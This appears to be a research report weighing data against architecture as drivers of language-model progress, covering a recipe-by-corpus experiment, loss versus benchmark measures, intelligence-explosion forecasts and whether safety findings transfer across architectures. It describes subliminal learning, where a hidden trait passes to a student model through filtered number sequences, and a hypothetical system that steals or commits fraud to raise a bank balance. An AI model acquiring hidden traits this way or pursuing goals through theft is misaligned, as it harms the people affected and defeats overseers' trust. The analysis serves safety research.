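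A model's behavior also depends on how it uses its features. If two networks have the same internal activity $h$ but turn it into predictions with different matrices, $W_Ah$ and $W_Bh$, their outputs can be completely different. Conversely, if one network rotates $h$ and its output matrix undoes the rotation, the activity of its individual neurons changes but its predictions stay the same. This may be why Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no similarity between the two models when they compared single neurons instead of features. Similar representations are evidence of similar behavior, but they can't replace a comparison of outputs.

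### Traits that depend on the starting weights

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that the same training data can change one model's behavior and not another's. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When the student started from the same model as the teacher, it named the owl as its favorite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12% before training. Students that started from a different model generally didn't pick up the preference.

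A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a common starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of both models, and suppose that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\delta$ to them. On the student's training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

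$$\delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher's weight change $\delta$ came from a training step that lowered some loss, such as one that is lower when the model praises owls, the student's step can't raise that loss and will usually lower it. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the change that gives the teacher its trait may have an unrelated effect in the student.

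This refutes the claim that a model's dataset alone determines its behavior, but it doesn't show that architecture matters. Two models can have the same architecture but different starting weights, though not the reverse. The experiments with language models mostly varied architecture and starting weights together.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits, whose starting weights were random and came from no dataset. A student could learn to recognize digits by imitating some of the teacher's non-digit outputs on meaningless images, but only if the two had started from the same random weights. Students with the same architecture but different starting weights didn't learn to do it. This result counts against another possible defense of Betker, that a language model's starting weights come from earlier training and so the student's full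 history of data still determines its behavior.

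## Experiments that divide past progress between data and models

The claim that most past progress came from better data is about the changes developers actually made, so it differs from all three versions of the claim about architecture. If the equal-compute version were true, changes to architecture could not have lowered loss for a given amount of compute, and any improvement would have come from something else. But evidence that most progress came from data would not prove the equal-compute version, because developers may have seldom changed the architecture.

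Comparisons of finished models are poor evidence for how much progress came from data, because developers change several things at once. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply to an essay by Steven Byrnes, points out that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched two model families from 2023 on the HellaSwag benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, and treats this as a sign of better methods. Byrnes, who has since revised the essay as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, because nobody trained Gopher's design on the other models' data.

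### Millidge's argument

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large part of the second category is better data. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite having a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the improvement to Qwen3's training data, which contains much more of the mathematics, code and question answering that benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably still knows more about some things that benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

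The example shows that models can improve greatly with very little change in architecture. It is weaker evidence about the effect of data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more tokens, which takes more compute.

Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes a test. Researchers could fix the compute, train models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, and see how much the recipe and the data each contribute to the gains.

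### A grid of recipes and corpora

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, J. Han, published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe includes the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the method for setting the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, as well as the architecture. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered web corpus.

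Patel and Han trained combinations of these with compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. At each budget they varied the model size and picked the size with the lowest held-out loss on the training corpus. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length, and they tuned the learning rate for most recipes.

Loss can't be used to rank models trained on different corpora if each model is tested on its own corpus, because easily predicted text gives a low loss whether or not it is good training data. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, an average of scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisy, so they trained models with at least three random seeds for each point on their scaling curves.

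They then looked for the smallest budget at which a newer corpus or recipe reached the score of the 2019 one at $10^{19}$ operations. The gain was 12.0 times for data and 3.7 times for models. Patel and Han put the data gain at 3.24 times the model gain, but savings in compute multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 12.0}{\ln 12.0+\ln 3.7}\approx0.66 .$$

By this measure, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain and models for one-third.

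Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora at $3.16\times10^{18}$ operations to check whether new recipes depend on new data. They fitted each score as an overall average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus, which explained 88% of the variance. A better corpus therefore seems to help old and new recipes by roughly similar amounts. The other 12% includes noise, since each combination had only one run.

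The reductions in compute from changing the recipe and the corpus overlap more than the gains in scores do. Changing both improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains gives 44 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to models. The changes they tested between an LSTM and a modern transformer together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7.

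Because of the overlap, how much credit each change gets can depend on which is counted first. Suppose that a developer starting from the 2019 setup would gain a factor of 12.0 by changing only the data, or 3.7 by changing only the recipe. If the developer changes the data first, the new recipe adds a factor of only $15/12.0\approx1.25$. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 3.7 and the data adds $15/3.7\approx4.1$, so the two contributions are nearly equal.

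### How far the result extends

The choice of benchmark affects how corpora rank. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's code, patents and parliamentary records are little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) indicates how much the measured benefit of data selection depends on the test. It compared training on web documents that resembled benchmark questions with training on unfiltered text. On average, unfiltered text required 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance, but the figure was 10.4 on ARC-Easy and only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Compared with a standard filter, the selection raised the average score on the ten targeted benchmarks from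 64.8 to 66.5 but lowered the average on 39 others from 46.3 to 44.2.

Common quality filters also favor text that resembles benchmarks, so some of what developers call data quality is resemblance to the test. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training datasets, trained its filter to prefer text that resembled instructions and answers to questions. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a test in which researchers hid benchmark questions in a large corpus, and this filter ranked them very high. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question that survives becomes about 20 times as common. Leaks probably aren't the main cause of the gains, though, because in the experiments with benchmark-like documents, removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points.

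The grid leaves out the largest change of architecture, because GPT-2 and OLMo 2 are both transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from LSTMs to transformers was 20 to 50 times at around $10^{19}$ operations. That estimate isn't based on the same benchmarks, but it suggests that an experiment starting a few years earlier could have found a larger gain from models than from data. The factor of 3.7 also includes changes other than architecture. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time, the choice of optimizer was among the larger gains, though still below a factor of two.

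Scale is another problem, since training Olmo Hybrid took about 25,000 times the largest compute budget in the grid. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiments with benchmark-like documents partly support this, since the best share of the corpus to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to a projected 30% at $10^{23}$. But selection still saved compute at every scale tested. Corpus size also matters more in larger runs, because a run that needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times.

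Patel and Han also argue that work on models was important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can slow everything down. For example, a normalization layer might have a compute multiplier of 1 in a small experiment at $10^{19}$ operations, meaning it saves nothing, but be necessary to keep a run at $10^{25}$ from collapsing.

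The grid also reproduces only part of the progress others have estimated. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of $2^9=512$ over six years, compared with 15 in the grid. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to improvements that appear only at larger scales or with longer contexts. The split between data and models could be very different for those improvements.

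### Why loss and benchmarks disagree about data

Ho and colleagues measured performance by perplexity on WikiText and Penn Treebank, a collection that includes newspaper text. Their rate implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3,360 to changes to models and to the balance between model size and data, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for data selection and everything else. This seems to put a low upper limit on the contribution of data, but the limit applies only to progress in predicting those texts.

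If a model learns the distribution $P$ of its training corpus perfectly, its excess loss on other text with distribution $Q$ is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$. A developer who removes web chatter and adds textbooks changes $P$. The model may then answer more exam questions correctly while its loss on newspaper text stays the same or rises. An estimate based on that loss would attribute no progress to the new data, while one based on exam scores would attribute a lot.

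Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) observed such a split in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained a classifier to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from a web crawl, kept the crawl's highest-scoring documents and trained 350-million-parameter models on them. As the filtering became stricter, the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, but their loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. For two reference sets, the strictest filters left that loss higher than no filtering did.

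This happens because the classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of both, and another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. The classifier ranks the second kind higher because it is ten times as common in the reference set as in the crawl, even though the first kind is four times as common in the reference set. The filtered corpus therefore overrepresents part of the reference set, and that part happens to resemble the benchmarks. When Nait Saada and colleagues used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, loss and accuracy improved together, so the disagreement depends on which text is used to measure loss.

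Rewriting text can have a similar effect. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact it had seen 100 times in exactly the same words, but could when the training text expressed the fact in varied ways. Loss on the original sentence wouldn't show this difference, because a model that has memorized a sentence predicts it very well.

Byrnes makes the same distinction when dividing up the falling cost of matching GPT-2. A program called nanochat can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. That is about a six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes suggests factors of 8 for data, 5 for learning algorithms, 6 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for engineering. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, so they don't confirm the grid's results. Byrnes gives data the largest factor because the comparison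 uses benchmarks instead of perplexity.

Loss and benchmarks can also rank training runs differently when the corpus stays the same. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a set of runs whose losses were all within 1% of the lowest, but the run with the lowest loss didn't have the highest benchmark score. The share of progress credited to models therefore also depends on which measure is used.

Testing models on a fixed text also doesn't separate the effects of data and models when both have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before. Better architectures, more compute or training data with more relevant code could each produce such a drop.

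### Epoch AI's review

Anson Ho, an author of the 2024 estimate, reconsidered it in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between the two models' algorithms explain a drop that large.

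Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for attributing most of the gain to data, and thinks its strongest point is about synthetic data, meaning data written by other models. But Ho isn't fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on such data and still found very fast progress. The other explanation is that a few changes, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, save more compute as training runs get larger. Ho concludes that both matter, and that better data more likely explains the progress of the past year, when training compute grew little.

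Synthetic data also makes it harder to divide progress between data and models. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training, better training data cut compute more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT's training depended on BERT, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

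Gains from reinforcement learning are even harder to credit to data or models alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after their main training runs, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which the grid doesn't cover. Millidge calls reinforcement learning an algorithmic advance that depends vitally on datasets, and counts the practice tasks that developers build for it as data. Someone who counts the training method as part of the model could credit the same gain to the model.

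## Which version arguments about AI progress need

Researchers estimate how much past progress came from data and how much from models, partly to learn what will drive progress next. People also use the idea that architecture hardly matters in arguments about safety and about competition between companies. But these arguments need different versions of the idea, and some also need assumptions that aren't part of any version. A common mistake is to cite evidence for one version and then rely on another.

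| Argument | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| No new architecture will speed up progress much | The equal-compute version, extended to designs nobody has tried |
| Present architectures will reach human-level AI with enough scale | An affordable cost, which the limit version doesn't promise |
| Data is the bottleneck | Quickly shrinking gains from better architectures when the data stays fixed, which no version states |
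| Competing labs' models will become interchangeable | The equal-loss version, plus shared data at every stage of training |
| Safety findings on today's models will hold for successors built differently | The equal-loss version on out-of-distribution inputs |

### No new architecture will speed up progress much

Anson Ho comes close to this argument in the newsletter post for Epoch AI. Making AI much more capable without more training compute would take either changes that work especially well at large scale or a great many smaller ones. Ho's inclination is that both are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. Applied to architecture, the argument has three premises:

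1. The architectures that researchers have tried reach about the same loss with the same compute.
2. Untried architectures would do no better.
3. A new architecture could speed up progress only by reaching a lower loss with the same compute.

The first premise is false as it stands, since LSTMs need many times the compute of transformers. A defender can make the weaker claim that gains since the transformer have been modest, which fits the measured multipliers of 1.5 to 1.8 for hybrids and model growth. The third premise leaves out the cost of running a model. Reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge numbers of answers, so an architecture that is cheaper to run also makes training cheaper, even if its loss is no lower.

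The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and past failures are weak evidence for it. Suppose researchers had picked 100 designs at random and none had brought a large gain. If a fraction $p$ of all designs would bring one, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. The failures would be compatible with 3 good designs in every 100, and a system able to test 10,000 designs might find 300 good ones. In practice, researchers mostly try variations on the transformer, which provide little evidence about very different designs. But they also try the most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones may be worse.

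The history of the transformer also counts against Ho's reasoning. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an unpublished argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers knew that attention could help train networks in parallel and carry information across long sequences. If Douglas is right, it would have been wrong to argue in 2016 that researchers would already have found a much better architecture if one existed.

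Some prominent researchers are pursuing new architectures. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, is chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, which says it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left (Sakana AI, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* that two former leaders of model development at OpenAI and Google have turned to next-generation architectures. One of them, Jerry Tworek, long believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, but now thinks it hasn't led to human-level AI. These choices show what well-informed people expect, but they aren't evidence that a better architecture exists.

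Sakana AI also warns that the first step toward a new approach may look like a step backward. Artificial neural networks existed for decades before they overtook their rivals in the 2010s. A test at equal compute could likewise reject a good design that starts out behind. Suppose that at $10^{18}$ operations a new design has 5% more excess loss than the standard one, but its loss falls faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.11. The new design would need 1.5 times as much compute to match the standard one at that scale, so a developer would probably drop it. At $10^{25}$ operations, the standard design would need 2.8 times as much compute to match the new one.

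### The software intelligence explosion

How hard it is to find better designs also matters for the forecast of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms and data used to train them. Those improvements make the systems better or more numerous researchers, which speeds up the next improvement.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on a number $r$, the returns to software research. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of training by $2^r$. In a simple model, hardware stays fixed and the AI systems' research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. If $R$ is the total effort so far, then in suitable units

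$$\frac{dR}{dt}=R^{\,r},$$

and each doubling of $R$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. With $r=1.5$, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long, so progress gets faster and faster. With $r=0.7$, each takes 1.23 times as long and the explosion fizzles out. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of $r$ are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

Ho thinks these estimates need two corrections, in opposite directions. First, the estimates assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while Ho's best guess is tenfold. For the same growth in research effort, the faster rate multiplies $r$ by $\ln 10/\ln 3\approx2.1$ and makes an explosion more likely.

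The second correction is for gains that grow with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, although nobody had improved either design. Most of the total gain they project comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The published estimates of $r$ attribute all such growth to research, but much of it may have come from running existing designs with more compute.

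Suppose, for example, that total research effort grew fourfold while efficiency grew 16-fold. Since $4^2=16$, $r$ appears to be 2, which implies an explosion. But if a factor of 8 came from using old ideas at larger scale, research contributed only a factor of 2, so $r$ is 0.5 and the forecast is a slowdown.

So some of the best evidence that architecture matters also suggests that software can't improve very quickly without more compute. This applies less to new designs than to old ones, because developers already train at very large scales. If somebody discovered a design today whose advantage grows with compute, developers could get the full benefit in their next large run, but it would be hard to recognize. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Automated researchers might have plenty of ideas and still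 have to wait for enough compute to test them.

The bottleneck may also be weaker for data. Ho suggests that AI systems might cause an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, meaning simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. If data drives most progress, a bottleneck inferred mainly from experiments on architecture deserves less weight. Ho now finds an explosion less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year.

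Others are more confident. Patel expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites a finding by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of AI assistance. This is direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but we can't tell from a single overall rate whether the gains came from better architectures, data or training methods. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

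### Present architectures will get there with enough scale

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the main ideas are in place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Applied to architecture, the argument requires that a large enough network of the present kind can compute what an AGI computes, that training on enough suitable data will find a close approximation of that computation, and that someone can afford the data and compute.

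The theorems about unlimited data and model size support the first premise and, under strong assumptions, the second, but not the third. The same reasoning applies to a table of word counts, which nobody proposes as a way to build AGI. The limit version of the claim applies equally to an architecture that could reach AGI with next year's computers and to one that would need more computers than the Earth could hold.

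A scaling law at least gives the compute needed for a given improvement. If excess loss falls as $C^{-0.11}$, halving it takes $2^{1/0.11}\approx545$ times as much compute, and halving it twice takes about 300,000 times as much. The industry might manage the first halving, but the second would be far harder. Nobody knows how low excess loss must be for AGI, or whether loss on text is the right measure for models that learn much of what they do from reinforcement learning.

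The better evidence for this argument is how much developers have already achieved without a new theory of intelligence. Patel points out that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before they could ask deep questions of their own. But a closed model's success can't vindicate a particular architecture when outsiders don't know which one it uses.

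In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), three researchers discuss technical obstacles that could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge describes a world in which AI becomes excellent at every task people put into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalizes well beyond those tasks. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects people may keep being amazed by each new model and then running into its weakest skills. More scale would fix these problems only if models generalize to situations their training doesn't cover, which the limit version doesn't guarantee.

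Charlie O'Neill asks how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. In this report's terms, that gap is the largest compute multiplier any better method could achieve. If the multiplier is small, new architectures can't speed up progress much, but present ones may still be too expensive to reach AGI. If it is large, present architectures might still reach AGI, but at a much higher cost than necessary. The first two arguments in the table are therefore independent, though people often treat them as one. Sakana AI separates them by saying that even if scaling the current approach can reach AGI, people would still want systems that use as little data or energy as the human brain.

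### Data is the bottleneck

Cindy Wu made this argument in response to Patel's forecast. Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them, and that this takes data and training environments. Patel quotes and replies to the objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

For data to be the bottleneck, three things must hold:

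1. Further progress requires data that developers don't yet have.
2. AI systems can't produce that data cheaply.
3. Better architectures can't make up for the shortage by learning much more from existing data.

People rarely state the third premise, and none of the three versions implies it. In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, more data lowers the term $B/D^{\beta}$, but so does an architecture with a smaller $B$. The hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained may be an example, although its slightly higher floor cancelled the benefit at large scale. Still, a shortage of data makes such an architecture more valuable to a company, unless further reductions in $B$ soon become impossible, and no experiment has shown that they will.

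Sakana AI argues the opposite by pointing to brains, which need far less data than current AI to generalize reliably. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people also learn from their senses and are born with what evolution built into them. But that inheritance is largely an inductive bias, so it supports the idea that a better design could replace a lot of data.

Wu's objection is mainly about reinforcement learning environments, a different kind of data from web text. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a data company makes one. To teach a model one kind of company buyout, for instance, the company hires an expert to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Leading labs buy thousands of these environments, and the industry supplying them is worth about $10 billion. If each new task continues to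 require an expert, data could limit progress even though text is plentiful.

Patel replies that past improvements in training data came from filtering and synthetic data, which are both machine-learning research, so AI that can do such research could continue them. As evidence, Patel cites the grid of recipes and corpora described in the previous section. But that experiment did not cover reinforcement learning or methods for making synthetic data. It supports the claim that better text produced much of the past gain in small models, but not the claim that AI can build the environments Wu has in mind.

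Patel also replies that AI research already has reliable measures of success, such as loss on held-out text. Held-out loss works well for comparing two architectures trained on the same data, but less well for judging new data, since loss and exam scores can rank corpora differently. Patel proposes some measures that don't depend on any corpus, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. These would be fairer tests of both data and architecture.

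Patel's strongest point is that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. The transformer's inventors wanted to improve translation, but their design also works well for predicting text and generating images. If one architecture can improve learning from so many kinds of data, data can't be the only thing that limits progress.

### Competing labs' models will become interchangeable

If the dataset determines the model, companies with the same data should end up with the same product. McGrew supports part of this argument in an interview with Sequoia Capital. He says much proprietary data records human effort, such as calling customers or conducting surveys, that competitors can now reproduce cheaply with AI. The exception is data that customers entrust to a company, such as their finances or personal preferences. In a podcast summarized in Web Directions' *State of RL/Reasoning*,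 Ashvin Nair, who has worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, says the major labs have converged on similar reinforcement learning methods.

To conclude that the models will be interchangeable, one needs four premises:

1. The labs use nearly the same data, including the tasks, answers and ratings they use after the main training run.
2. Their models reach nearly the same loss.
3. Models with the same data and loss behave the same, whatever their architecture.
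4. Customers care only about that behavior, and not about price, speed or privacy.

The first premise may become more accurate over time if several labs buy environments from the same suppliers. Data also spreads through distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Ho says this could help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. But Ho says some labs clearly have better algorithms and data than others. One of Ho's papers assumed that all labs were equally good at any given time, and Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times too high.

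Similar methods and shared data also don't guarantee equal results. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 scored very differently on some benchmarks after almost the same further training, and experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model's starting weights matter.

People usually support the third premise by pointing out that different architectures get similar average scores. This is the weakest form of the equal-loss version, and a customer who wants to switch models needs a stronger one. Suppose two models each complete 90% of a company's tasks. If they fail on the same 10%, the company can switch without noticing. If their failures never overlap, one in nine of the tasks that used to work will fail after the switch. The gaps in retrieval between transformers and linear models show that such failures can be systematic.

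The prediction that models will become interchangeable also doesn't require the equal-loss version. Customers may stop caring which model they use if every lab adopts the same architecture, or if all models become good enough for a task. The prediction could therefore come true even if architecture matters.

### Safety findings will hold for successors built differently

Suppose a developer has tested a transformer thoroughly and found that it doesn't deceive its users, and the next model will be a hybrid. For the finding to carry over, the hybrid must be trained on similar data, including the data for safety training, and must learn from it about equally well. Both conditions could hold, but the two models must also react alike to inputs that were rare or absent in training, because the worst failures may happen in unfamiliar situations.

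Zack M. Davis's *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation* (2024) shows why the last condition is hard to support. Davis wanted to replace the picture of AI training as breeding an animal that might turn on its owner, so the essay avoids terms such as "neural network" and describes training as fitting a curve to examples. A loss function means nothing without the data it scores, so, in Davis's words, "the model is the dataset".

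An acquaintance had asked Davis why networks should keep generalizing well as they become more capable. Davis answers that a function approximator is still a function approximator when it gets larger, just as a curve made of straight pieces is still one when it has more pieces. This is true, but it doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't say which function the network has learned. Consider two functions that small networks can represent exactly:

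$$f(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad g(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are function approximators, and both give $x$ for every input between 0 and 1. If all the training examples lie in that range, both fit the dataset perfectly, and more examples from the range will never distinguish them. But at $x=3$, $f$ gives 3 and $g$ gives −1.

Several readers raised versions of this objection when discussing the essay. One argued that people have to trust the network's inductive biases outside the training distribution, since training has put no pressure on its behavior there. Another pointed out that a theory of generalization needs a definition of "simple", and that nobody has one that fits the results. A tiny circuit can decide whether a few hidden positions in a string contain an odd number of ones, but networks have great difficulty learning to do this from slightly noisy examples. Scientists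 struggled for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, yet networks learned to do it. The reader wrote that without a definition that explains both cases, people could only respond to a catastrophe by saying "so power-seeking was simpler after all".

A third reader asked how the network computes its function. In chess, looking several moves ahead is so useful that a network trained to play well probably learns some kind of search. Two networks, one that searches and one that recognizes patterns, could choose the same moves in familiar positions but different moves in a strange one. The writer Gwern objected more broadly that calling something "just" function approximation rules out nothing, because the description fits dangerous programs as well as harmless ones. Davis's analogy also doesn't describe transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One commenter noted that they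 aren't made of straight pieces, since attention changes how information flows depending on the input.

Davis didn't claim that AI is safe, and allowed in the essay that a network might contain something like an agent with its own goals. Davis later explained that the essay was meant to get readers to think about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data. Interpolation describes well what a model does between familiar examples, but it gives much less guidance about inputs far from all of them.

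The existing experiments don't fill this gap. The agreement between U-Nets and transformers largely disappeared on inpainting, and transformers with different positional encodings can diverge on texts longer than any in their training. None of the language-model studies described earlier matched two architectures for loss, gave them the same safety training and compared their responses to unusual requests. Average loss can't replace such a test because rare inputs hardly affect it.

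Experts also disagree about how far good behavior in today's models is evidence of how later ones will behave, as Kokotajlo and Erdil did in their debate with Patel. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who invented a widely used method for training models on human preferences, says that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These doubts are mostly about how capable later models will be, and a change of architecture would add to the uncertainty.

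Some findings are more likely than others to still hold after a change of architecture. Davis describes a system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account and then searches for those that increase it most. If theft and fraud increase the balance, the system will steal, even if its network generalizes exactly as its designers expected. The danger comes from the goal, so it applies to a hybrid as much as to a transformer. A method that detects deception by reading a particular pattern of activity inside a transformer depends much more on the architecture. Developers would have to test it again on the hybrid, even if the two models had the same loss.
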